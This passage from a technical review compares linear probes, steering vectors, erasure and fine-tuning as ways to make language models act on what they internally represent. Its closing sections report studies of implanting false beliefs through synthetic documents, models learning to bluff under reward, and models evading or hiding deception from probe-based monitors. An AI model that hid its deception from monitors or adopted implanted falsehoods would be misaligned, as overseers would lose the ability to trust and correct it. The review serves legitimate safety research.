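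One fixed vector can do this because "unanswerable" is the same reply to every question. Suppose the score for declining is 2 points below the score of the model's top-scoring answer on a question it would get wrong, and 3 points below on a question it would get right. Adding 2.5 points to the score for declining makes the model decline the first question and still answer the second. Adding 4 points makes it decline both.

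No such number would supply a missing fact. The vector is the same for every question and doesn't contain particular answers such as "Canberra" or "1911", so the fact has to come from the rest of the model.

Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B's confidence, which changed how often it answered much more than how accurate its answers were. Under the strongest steering towards low confidence, it answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under the strongest steering towards high confidence, it answered 93.0% and got 53.7% of those right.

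Steering raised the share of questions answered correctly from about 20% to 50% and the share answered incorrectly from about 14% to 43%, so the additional answers were right about as often as they were wrong. It made the model answer more often but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

An edit may still make the model give a correct answer if the model already assigns that answer a fairly high probability. That would explain why steering helped on TruthfulQA, where the true answer often competes with a popular misconception, but not on trivia that a small model may never have learned. One test of this explanation would be to sort the wrong trivia answers by the right answer's probability before the edit.

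## Why readable information may fail to control the action

When a probe reads a fact accurately but an edit along the probe's direction has little effect, there are at least six possible explanations. More than one can hold at once, and which ones hold may differ between tasks. Each leads to a testable prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not use what the probe reads | Behaviour stays the same without the information | Erase the information |
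| The action depends on a richer representation | Larger edits work where a single direction fails | Patch larger parts of the hidden state |
| The task itself needs the same direction | Edits and erasures break correct answers | Compare the damage with that from other directions |
| Adding a vector cannot produce the required state | Nonlinear edits work where added vectors fail | Train a nonlinear edit on the same examples |
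| Later layers compensate | The edit's effect fades before the output | Probe later layers after the edit |
| The edit stops short of a threshold | Probabilities shift but the choice does not | Record probabilities at several doses |

### Whether the model uses the information

A probe can score well by exploiting regularities in its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed detecting this with control tasks, in which researchers train a second probe of the same kind on the same hidden states but with randomly reassigned labels. The second probe's accuracy shows how well a probe can score by memorising examples or favouring common labels. The first probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the second probe's.

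Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran this control on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the task was to name an object's colour, the right colour was among the probe's top ten guesses for 82% to 88% of objects, but the control reached 88% to 99%. There are so few common colours that a probe can do this well without any information about the object. When the task was to give a word's first letter, the probe scored 91.2% in one version of Gemma 2 9B and the control scored 34.6%, so the selectivity was 0.57.

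Even high selectivity does not show that the model uses the information. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests for use by erasing the information from the hidden states and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the model probably did not depend on that information at that point.

An edit can appear to erase information that the model still represents. Liu removed three directions from Llama 3.1 8B's representations that distinguished types of wrong medical answer. On the examples used to find the directions, a classifier's accuracy at identifying these types fell from 51.4% to 25.8%, below chance. But when Liu found the directions in one half of the data and tested their removal on the other, accuracy barely changed. The information was evidently still available along other directions, so the model could still have used it.

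*Confidence is Not Competence* (Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's estimate of its own chances of success does not influence its problem-solving. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from the last prompt token, whether a model would solve a problem. On maths problems matched for length and topic, the probe was right 74.4% of the time. They then took problems that the probe predicted the model would fail and steered the model along the probe's weights.

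| Task | Probe's probability of success | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hard maths | 0.04 → 0.97 | 8.4% → 8.4% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.11 → 0.95 | 12.6% → 12.8% |
| Coding | 0.08 → 0.96 | 10.9% → 10.8% |
| Planning | 0.15 → 0.94 | 13.1% → 13.1% |

The change in the probe's output shows little about the rest of the model, because it follows from arithmetic. The probe's score is w·h plus a constant, where w is the probe's weights and h is the hidden state. Adding αw to h raises the score by α|w|², whatever the rest of the model does. Moving the probability from 0.04 to 0.97 requires raising the score by about 6.7, which any large enough α will do.

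The unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the model ignores the signal either. A model could use its confidence to decide whether to attempt a problem, but more confidence wouldn't give it a method it lacks. When Kumaran and colleagues steered confidence in Gemma 3 27B, for example, the main change was in how often the model declined to answer.

Sanyal and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation based on the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of hidden states occupies:

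participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

Each λ is the variance along one of the main axes. The ratio is 10 if the variance is spread evenly over ten axes, and 1 if it all lies along one. The ratio was 34 to 44 before the model answered and 16 to 18 while it reasoned. They conclude that a small push in the larger space cannot redirect the process in the smaller one, but this does not follow from the ratios, since a push can still affect whichever dimensions the later process uses. Zavattari and colleagues edited the same token position, and Qwen then acted in most of the cases where it had asked a needless question.

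### Whether the probe finds only a part

Suppose a model chooses its action from ten numbers in the hidden state, and a probe can classify nearly every case from any one of them. Changing only one leaves the other nine at values that support the old action. This would explain why copying a small subspace never produced the intended move in the maze, while replacing the whole window sometimes did. But replacing the whole window also copies everything else from the other run, so the result has several other possible explanations.

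Sobotka and colleagues reply that any later component could read the same linear signal as the probe. The architecture allows this, but that does not show that the model learned to do it. Training strengthens a connection only if doing so improves the model's output on the training data, and careful use of an opponent's move frequencies may seldom help the model predict ordinary text.

After reading the belief, the model must also multiply it by the payoffs in the prompt. These payoffs change from game to game, so no fixed linear map can do the multiplication.

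This objection does not affect Sobotka and colleagues' main finding, which comes from comparing the model's payoffs with those that the decoded belief would support. The comparison involves no edit, so it holds whether or not the model uses the probe's direction. Their steering result is more ambiguous, because its limited effect could mean either that beliefs have little influence on actions or that the model mostly relies on a different representation of the belief.

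### A direction that the task also needs

Liu's medical study is a much more thorough attempt to correct errors by steering. Llama 3.1 8B answered 10,178 exam questions ten times each, reasoning in text before every answer. Liu classed a wrong answer as "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and the model got the same question right in at least six of its ten attempts. Over 99% of wrong answers were that long, so the label mostly means that the model usually gets the question right. It applied to 31% of the wrong answers.

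A linear probe on the last token of the answer separated overthinking from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other". Its balanced accuracy was 62.3%, because it identified only 34% of the overthinking cases. At the end of the prompt, balanced accuracy was 54.4%, where chance is 50%, so most of the signal appears while the model is writing. Telling overthinking from correct answers was easier, with 81.5% accuracy.

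Liu tested 29 steering configurations on 1,273 questions, and also tested erasure and a learned edit. The table shows some of the results.

| Edit | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Direction for the detected failure type, one layer | −0.2 |
| Same, three layers | +0.2 |
| Same, five layers | −1.6 |
| Directions found at the end of the prompt, four versions | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Direction shared by all failure types | −12.1 |
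| Overthinking direction erased | −3.6 |
| Random directions erased, average of ten | +0.3 |
| Learned nonlinear edit | +2.8 |

None of the steering configurations reliably raised accuracy. Each test alone could have missed a small gain (the 95% confidence interval for the first row, for example, runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points). But nine configurations in Qwen2.5-7B had no clear effect either, and targeted steering again produced no gain on 300 science and maths questions.

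The edits did affect the model's answers. Between 38% and 56% changed in the three conditions that Liu examined most closely, though some would have changed anyway because the model sampled its answers. Steering along the overthinking direction or the shared direction introduced 2 to 3.6 times as many errors as it corrected. The probe's confidence on a question did not predict whether steering would help (r = −0.002), so using that confidence to decide when to steer would be unlikely to help.

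To explain the failure, Liu measured how much of each direction was specific to one type of failure. If v is the direction for one type and s is the average direction over three types, then

specificity ratio = |v − (projection of v onto s)|² / |v|²

The ratio was 0.119, so about 88% of the direction's squared length lay along the shared axis, which separates right answers from wrong ones in general. When Liu shuffled the failure labels, the average ratio was 0.370, which corresponds to about 63%, so the overlap is greater than expected from comparing groups of wrong answers alone.

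Liu suggests that the failure signal shares its direction with the computation that produces correct answers, so shifting activations along that direction disturbs both. The erasure result supports this, since erasing the overthinking direction fixed 131 answers but broke 177 (p = 0.010), while erasing random directions caused no net loss of correct answers on average.

This evidence is only suggestive. The ten random erasures had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the loss of 3.6 points is only about two standard deviations from their average. Random directions are also a weak control because they tend to miss whatever the model uses most, as Luo and colleagues found with steering. Erasing other directions along which hidden states vary a lot would be a fairer control. Erasing an overthinking direction computed a second way led to a loss of 2.1 points, which could be chance (p = 0.12).

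Liu also acknowledges that correct reasoning may itself require the direction, in which case there may be no separate error signal to disentangle. Erasing the direction would do damage under either reading, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

Liu calculated a ratio of 0.999 for refusal, which steering can change, compared with at most 0.21 for overthinking. Two behaviours are too few to establish a rule, and the measure is also biased towards refusal because refusal was not one of the failure types used to define the shared axis. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, almost any unrelated direction is nearly perpendicular to that axis, so a random direction would also score close to 1. A high ratio therefore cannot show that a direction controls behaviour.

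The learned edit gives some support to the idea of a shared direction. It used a small neural network that could change each hidden state differently, which might let it separate the failure signal from the rest of the computation. It fixed 140 answers and broke 104 (p = 0.025), but after so many other attempts, one result at this level of significance could easily be due to chance.

The hidden states were more useful for deciding which answers to trust. Liu ranked the model's test answers using a separate probe for correctness. Answers in the top 60% were right 72.3% of the time, 5.5 points above the model's overall accuracy. Taking the most common of ten answers to each question gave 72.7% accuracy on all the questions, but used ten times the compute.

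### What a linear edit can reach

Adding a vector may also fail because no vector of that kind produces the state that the action requires. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to identify such cases in advance with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier hidden state, skipping the layers in between. Billa counted how often the right answer then had the highest score, first with the hidden state unchanged and then after a small neural network had adjusted it.

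Billa distinguishes three cases:

1. If the answer cannot be read even with the network's help, the concept is not yet present and no steering method will work.
2. If the network finds the answer but the logit lens doesn't, adding a difference of class means will fail, though a nonlinear method might work.
3. If the logit lens finds the answer, adding a difference of class means will work.

Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the logit lens's best accuracy closely predicted how far steering could raise the probability of a target answer, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary probes predicted this poorly. In Gemma 2 2B, a trained linear probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect. In one demonstration, steering from "London" towards "Paris" at layer 22 made the model continue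 "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while the same method had no effect at layer 13.

Liu cites this work as showing that some concepts are provably out of reach of linear edits, but Billa reports correlations, not a proof. The supporting argument assumes that the output step C is roughly linear:

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

This covers the vector d's direct effect on the output but not its effects through the layers in between. The tests used only single-token answers. Part of the correlation comes from concepts that the logit lens could barely read and steering could barely move. Without those concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones.

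Nadaf's results seem to contradict Billa's rule. Nadaf steered with function vectors, here the difference between average hidden states with and without worked examples in the prompt. For each of 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf checked whether steering and the logit lens each reached 10% accuracy. The lens's output counted as correct if the answer was among the top ten tokens at some layer.

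| Of 72 task-model combinations | Steering worked | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens found the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens did not | 10 | 1 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector added at layer 4 made the model name the right capital city 88% of the time, although the logit lens never found more than 5.6% of the answers in the unsteered model. A neural network probe could find the answer in five of the ten combinations where steering worked but the lens failed. In the other five, every decoder Nadaf tried failed.

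The two studies can be partly reconciled. Billa steers towards one fixed answer, so the vector has to favour that answer's token. Nadaf's vector is the same for every country and seems to start a task that later layers carry out. An agent needs the second kind of edit to act on its beliefs, because the right action differs from case to case.

The scoring may also exaggerate Nadaf's contrast. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a reply of up to five tokens, but the lens was scored only on the next token. Even after steering, the lens detected at most 7.8% of the capitals. In the last layer, the lens matches the model's own output, so it should have detected far more capitals there if the steered model had usually begun its reply with them. Some of the "unreadable" answers may therefore have come a token or two later.

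*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt can produce the same hidden state as steering. Prompts are finite sequences of tokens, so one could list all the hidden states they produce, whereas steering can move a state anywhere in a continuous space. Similarly, adding a random fraction to a whole number almost never gives another whole number.

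In the proof, the squared distance between a steered state and a prompt's natural state is a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. So if the two states differ for one choice of weights, they differ for almost all choices.

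The theorem assumes random initial weights, a finite number of training steps, smooth activation functions such as GELU, and exact arithmetic. It covers random vectors and differences of class means. Someone could design a vector to match another prompt's state at one token, but the two runs would almost surely differ at the next token.

The theorem concerns only exact matches. Even a change in the last decimal place, with no effect on behaviour, would turn a hidden state into one that no prompt can produce. The theorem applies equally to edits that work and edits that fail, so it cannot explain why only some work. But it does mean that a successful edit is no proof that some prompt would lead the model through the same computation.

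Mishra and colleagues tested whether prompts could produce the hidden states that steering creates, using three models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They searched token by token for prompts that matched each state, and recovered the original prompts from unsteered states but found no match for steered ones. The tokens closest to the steered states usually reproduced the original prompt, so steering had not made the states look like those of a different request.

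### Compensation in later layers

Later layers might undo an edit before it affects the output. The Othello network partly restored the old board after each edit, and Basu and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their failed triage edits but did not test it. A model can also correct itself after reading its own off-topic text, but that is a different process that happens over many tokens.

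To test for compensation, researchers can decode the later layers after an edit, as Nadaf did with the logit lens. When steering made Mistral 7B Instruct name the colours of objects, the lens's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 91.8%, so the edit's effect lasted. In Llama and Gemma, on tasks that the lens could not read, steering changed the output but left almost no trace that the lens could detect. A fading signal in a decoder therefore does not by itself show that the model has undone an edit.

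Billa's measurements suggest that later layers do not cancel every disturbance. Small random pushes changed Gemma 2 2B's output scores more at layer 18 than at layer 24 (1,038 versus 415 per unit of push). However, a model could still correct specific kinds of edit, and a push of the same length may be relatively larger in an earlier layer. Liu also found no gain from steering five neighbouring layers at once. This counts against compensation as the main problem there, though layers after those five could still have corrected the edit.

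### A threshold for changing the action

An edit can also move a model towards the right action, but not far enough to produce it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models this for steering combined with examples in the prompt. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements. They included up to 128 earlier answers that fitted a persona, such as that of a narcissist, in the prompt, and steered the model towards or away from the same persona.

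Their model predicts the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona. If p is the probability of that answer, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at even odds. With N examples and a steering strength of m,

log-odds = am + b + γNᵏ

Here b is the model's starting tendency, a is its sensitivity to steering, and γ and k describe how quickly the examples add up, with k below 1. The probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

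Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and k = 0.5. With 16 examples and no steering, the log-odds are −6 + 4 = −2, so the probability is 11.9%.

| Examples in the prompt | No steering | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 16 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 36 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% |

The same edit with m = 1 adds less than two percentage points when the prompt has no examples, but 38 points when it has 16. Reaching even odds takes 36 examples without steering, 16 with m = 1, and four with m = 2.

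The model's predictions correlated closely with Llama's behaviour on steering strengths held out of the fit (r = 0.98), and just as closely in Llama 3.1 70B. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages over many prompts, so it may describe individual decisions less well. The pattern it describes also broke down above a steering strength of about 1.5 to 3, depending on the persona, and answers approached chance at very high strengths. In another language model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

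Mishra and colleagues argue that prompting and steering are not equivalent, because no prompt reproduces a steered state. Their result is compatible with the log-odds model, because that model describes the output, and different hidden states can produce the same output probabilities.

The ask-or-act results are consistent with a threshold, since the stronger dose flipped far more needless questions than the milder one in most models. A study that counts only flips at one weak dose could easily miss this effect. Recording the log-odds at several doses would show whether an edit moves the model in the right direction.

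A stronger edit has the same drawback here as in steering a model to decline questions. It adds the same amount whatever the input, so it can correct wrong decisions without changing correct ones only if the wrong decisions lie closer to the decision boundary than the correct ones. A threshold is also unlikely to explain Liu's results, because those edits changed many answers and introduced more errors than they corrected.

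## Writing the correction into the model's weights

Steering has to run every time the agent makes a decision. The harness needs access to the hidden states, probes that still work, and code that changes the right vector at the right token. Training the correction into the weights removes these requirements, so the edited model runs on ordinary software. But the new weights act on every input. A model that should ask fewer needless questions has to learn when a question is needed, which a gate determines during steering.

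Several studies below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, W′ = W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and B and A have rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of the about 16.8 million in W.

### Training only the layers where the decision was found

Zavattari and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the five models from their study of needless questions. The training data contained their simulated supervisor's corrections, such as "ACTION: b2" in place of a question, and the models' own replies from episodes that needed no correction. They trained two versions of each model on the same data. One changed only the layers around the site where steering had flipped the decision (layers 24 to 31 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B), and the other changed all layers. In Qwen, the first had 3.3 million trainable parameters and the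 second had 15 million.

They set four criteria for each edit before the runs:

1. The supervisor intervenes at most half as often.
2. The supervisor's burden falls by at least half, where burden = (episodes watched + 2 × interventions) / all episodes.
3. The model asks at most ten fewer questions about roughly 100 ambiguous requests.
4. The score on a 50-item test of general abilities falls by at most five points.

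| Model | Confined edit: runs passed | All layers: runs passed | Reason for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | All layers: 11 to 14 fewer needed questions |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Confined: never asked |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Confined: 12 to 15 fewer needed questions |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Confined: 51 to 92 fewer needed questions; all layers: 15 fewer in one run |
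| Phi-4 (14B) | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Confined: burden fell too little in two runs |

In Qwen, the confined edit cut the burden by 84% to 86%. Training all layers cut it by 78% to 86%, but the model stopped asking some questions it needed to ask. In 9 to 15 of 100 episodes, it also repeated questions the user had already answered, which the original model had not done. In one comparison on the same scenarios, the burden was 0.225 with the confined edit and 0.385 with gated steering, so training can reduce the burden more than steering.

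Across all five models, training all layers passed in nine of 13 runs and the confined edit in four. Some of these results depend on only a few questions. Training all layers missed the third criterion by one to four questions in Qwen, and the confined edit missed it by two to five in OLMo. Qwen's three runs used different data but the same training seed. When the researchers retrained it on the first dataset with two new seeds, both runs passed, though one lost the maximum number of questions allowed. The failures in gemma and Mistral-Nemo are much clearer; the edited gemma, for example, acted on all 100 ambiguous requests.

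The comparison also changes both where the edit is made and how many weights are trained. Training an equally narrow band of layers elsewhere in the network would separate these effects, but the researchers do not report doing this. They did vary the width of the band in Gemma, which could not learn the corrections with three layers. With eight to 12 layers it learned never to ask, and with 18 of its 26 layers it learned to ask only when the request was ambiguous. Learning to always act seems to take less capacity than learning when to ask, though the capacity needed varies by model, and eight layers were enough in Qwen.

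### Two rules that failed

After testing the first two models, Zavattari and colleagues wrote down a prediction rule: a confined edit would work if the behaviour direction was nearly perpendicular to the "question style" direction, as in Qwen but not in gemma. In OLMo, the cosine similarity of the two directions was only 0.07, so the edit should have worked under this rule, but it failed in all three runs.

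A second rule predicted that the model would lose needed questions if the decision site was near the middle of the network, because the many later layers could absorb the edit. Both rules correctly predicted failure in Mistral-Nemo. In Phi-4, the first rule predicted that the confined edit would pass, and the second predicted that it would lose too many needed questions. In the first run, the model lost nine, which is within the limit, but the burden fell by only 28%, so both predictions were wrong. The researchers decided not to try a third rule.

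The evidence against the second rule is weak, because Phi-4's later runs had different results. The second run lost 11 needed questions, as the second rule predicts, and the third passed every criterion, as the first rule predicts. The burden is also a noisy measure for Phi-4, since most of it comes from the supervisor watching episodes that need no intervention. Total errors per 200 scenarios fell in all three runs, from 28 to 10, 38 to 15 and 33 to 3.

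All the scenarios in these tests were new but of the same kind as in training. Qwen scored 84% on the general test before training and 84% to 86% after, which suggests little damage. That test doesn't measure whether the agent also asks fewer needless questions in other tasks. The study reports no probe readings from the edited models, so it is unclear whether training made the decision depend on the model's belief about ambiguity or taught the model some other way to tell the requests apart.

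### Editing facts and their consequences

Research on editing facts had already found that locating information does not show where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined this with causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which researchers add noise to the representation of the input, restore individual hidden states from a clean run, and see which ones bring back the correct answer. The results did not indicate which layer was best to edit when replacing one fact with another, and edits could succeed in layers other than those where tracing had located the fact. In one variant of the task, the tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

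When an edit changes one fact in a model, it should also update the facts that follow from it. If the edited model places a company's head office in Rome instead of Oslo, it should also place the office in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark for these related updates and found that prominent editing methods often fail to make them. This is a serious weakness for agents, because their actions often depend on what follows from a fact. For example, an agent booking a visit to the head office needs to know which country's travel rules apply.

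Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether implanted facts reach an agent's actions. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity, one at a time and by three methods:

- **Prompting:** a system prompt argued for the false fact.
- **Direct weight editing:** a method called AlphaEdit rewrote individual associations, such as the usual oven temperature for baking cakes.
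- **Synthetic documents:** the researchers used LoRA to train the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook pages and other texts that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

They then gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered but was not stated. For example, a model with the false belief that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven. Prompting and synthetic documents usually led the model to use the false fact, except when it was absurd. Direct editing with AlphaEdit mostly failed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because the researchers had to break multi-paragraph descriptions into the single-sentence edits it accepts.

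The model often abandoned facts implanted by prompting when the researchers told it to question what it had learned, or when another model argued against those facts for four turns. It kept most facts implanted by training on synthetic documents, though it gave up the least plausible ones more easily. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning had little effect on whether the model kept facts implanted this way. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

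Training can therefore change a belief in a way that affects actions several steps removed from it. However, as with belief steering, the new belief may influence actions no more than the old one did, and these tests did not measure whether the model acts on its beliefs more reliably than before.

Slocum and colleagues also trained new truth probes on the edited models, using unrelated general-knowledge questions, and checked that the probes worked on other sets of true and false statements. For most facts implanted by prompting or synthetic documents, the probes classified the false version as true and the original as false. Yet the models often abandoned the prompted facts when challenged, so a probe classifying a fact as true does not show that the model will stand by it.

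In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to separate false statements from true ones. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted with synthetic documents. Even when a probe caught a falsehood, it may have detected traces of the training text rather than the model's disbelief. The synthetic documents, for instance, contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

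### Training models to retract wrong answers

Yang and Jia used LoRA to train the models from their retraction study to add "is the correct answer" after correct answers and "is not the correct answer" after wrong ones. The table shows how often the models retracted answers before and after training. The figures for correct answers are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Model and questions | Wrong answers retracted | Correct answers retracted |
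|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, people by profession and birthplace | 26% → 85% | 3% → 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, celebrity children | 15% → 90% | 4% → 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, people by profession and birthplace | 11% → 79% | 1% → 16% |
| Olmo2-7B, people by profession and birthplace | 13% → 85% | 0.2% → 11% |

Training comes much closer to repair than steering did, since steering Llama towards "wrong" made it retract correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. But training had the advantage of labelled examples from the same task. Yang and Jia tested each trained model only on the kind of question it had trained on, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to other kinds.

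Yang and Jia applied the original probes, without retraining them, to the trained models. The probes still predicted retraction, and they distinguished correct from wrong answers better than before. Yang and Jia conclude that training gave the models more accurate beliefs. The original steering vectors also still worked. Steering towards "wrong" made the trained Llama retract every wrong answer and nearly every correct one.

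These results suggest that the probed direction kept its role in retraction, but the probe may no longer measure quite the same thing. The probe reads the hidden state immediately after the answer, when the trained model is about to write a verdict, so a better score could partly reflect the planned verdict. Applying the old probe to unrelated true and false statements would help check this.

### Rewarding better decisions

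Reinforcement learning can train decisions without anyone labelling the right action. Schmied and colleagues had Gemma2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters write their reasoning, press a button in the bandit game and receive a reward based on the outcome. After 30,000 updates, both models lost less reward compared with optimal play, and the smaller model tried more of the buttons. Adding a one-point bonus for pressing each untried button further raised the share of buttons the smaller model tried, from 50% to 70%.

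The researchers report that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but their figures for the gap came from a 27-billion-parameter model that had not received this training. The main results for the trained models show more exploration and higher rewards, which do not directly measure how often a model acts on its own calculations.

Another result suggests that exploration was the main problem. When the researchers made the 27-billion-parameter model try every button at the start, it nearly matched the upper confidence bound rule, so it could evidently choose well once it had the information. The bonus for untried buttons may therefore have worked by changing what the model sought, without much changing its ability to use information.

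The main tests used the same kinds of game as the training. In tic-tac-toe, which required separate training, the smaller model's average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. The evidence for the models' knowledge came from their written reasoning, not from probes, so the study does not show whether their internal representations changed.

Reinforcement learning can also create a gap between representation and action. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a program was correct. The answer "buggy" earned a reward r only if the model gave an input on which the program failed. The answer "correct" earned b without any check, even when it was wrong. If p is the chance that the model's evidence of a bug is valid, being honest about a buggy program pays more on average when

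pr / b > 1

With p = 0.7 and b = 1, for example, a reward of r = 1.2 gives honesty an expected payoff of 0.84, so bluffing has the higher payoff. Raising the reward to 1.6 gives honesty 1.12, which makes it the better choice. Across programs, logic puzzles and maths problems, honesty never collapsed in runs with a ratio above 1. It collapsed in many runs with a ratio below 1, although some runs just below 1 recovered because the models' evidence improved during training.

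In one version of the logic puzzles, a linear probe trained before reinforcement learning could still read the truth after the reward had led the model to bluff. Rewarding "buggy" too heavily, at a ratio of 3, made both code models call about half of the correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov used new examples for these tests but kept the same tasks.

### Using probe readings as the training signal

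A probe can also supply the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this approach to reduce false claims in long answers from Gemma 3 12B:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. The model receives each suspicious claim in a separate prompt and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for a high score, provided that the text is also clear and relevant.

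The researchers trained the probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from the model making fewer false claims after a correction was inserted into its answer, and the other 13 came from the corrections themselves. Much of the benefit came from the monitoring and inserted corrections, since using them with an untrained model reduced false claims by roughly 31%.

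The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so it had not simply become less informative. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little, which suggests that the training did little harm to its other abilities but does not show that it became more factual on other tasks. Gemini also graded the final results, so any consistent errors it made could have affected both the training and the evaluation.

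Prasad and colleagues checked the reward probes by applying them to hidden states from the trained model instead of the original. The corrections the probes selected were about equally successful, so the probes still seemed to rank corrections the same way. During training, the probes had scored the trained model's text using hidden states from a frozen copy of the original model, so changes to the trained model's own hidden states did not directly affect the score. The trained model could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote.

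*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which the training process changes the hidden states that the probe reads. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with LoRA to lower a dishonesty probe's score z, which is positive when the probe detects dishonesty. For a single probe, the loss for each token is

loss = max(0, 1 + z)

A token with a score of 2 has a loss of 3, and one with a score of −1 or below has no loss. The model can reduce this loss by becoming more honest or by moving its hidden states to where the probe no longer detects dishonesty. The researchers found that a frozen probe was easy to exploit this way, so they kept updating the probe on the model as it changed. They also added a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour on ordinary requests.

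With the updated probes, the model became more honest on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. For instance, the trained model rejected a user's claim that the T. rex never existed, while the original model wrote an article supporting it. The training prompts came from a different dataset, so this is some evidence that the model improved outside the training task. But the researchers chose the version with the highest MASK score among those that kept at least 95% of the original's general performance, so its score may be somewhat too high.

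A newly trained probe could detect dishonesty about as well in the edited model as in the original, so the information was still available. This does not show that the old probe would still work. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that training against a deception detector can make a model honest or teach it to hide its deception.

A probe can also fail when nobody has trained the model against it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely. Probes trained only on examples where the model followed honest instructions ranked true and false almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near zero. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive examples separated them perfectly at the final layer. An old probe's accuracy may therefore drop suddenly because its score has changed meaning, even though the model still represents the truth.
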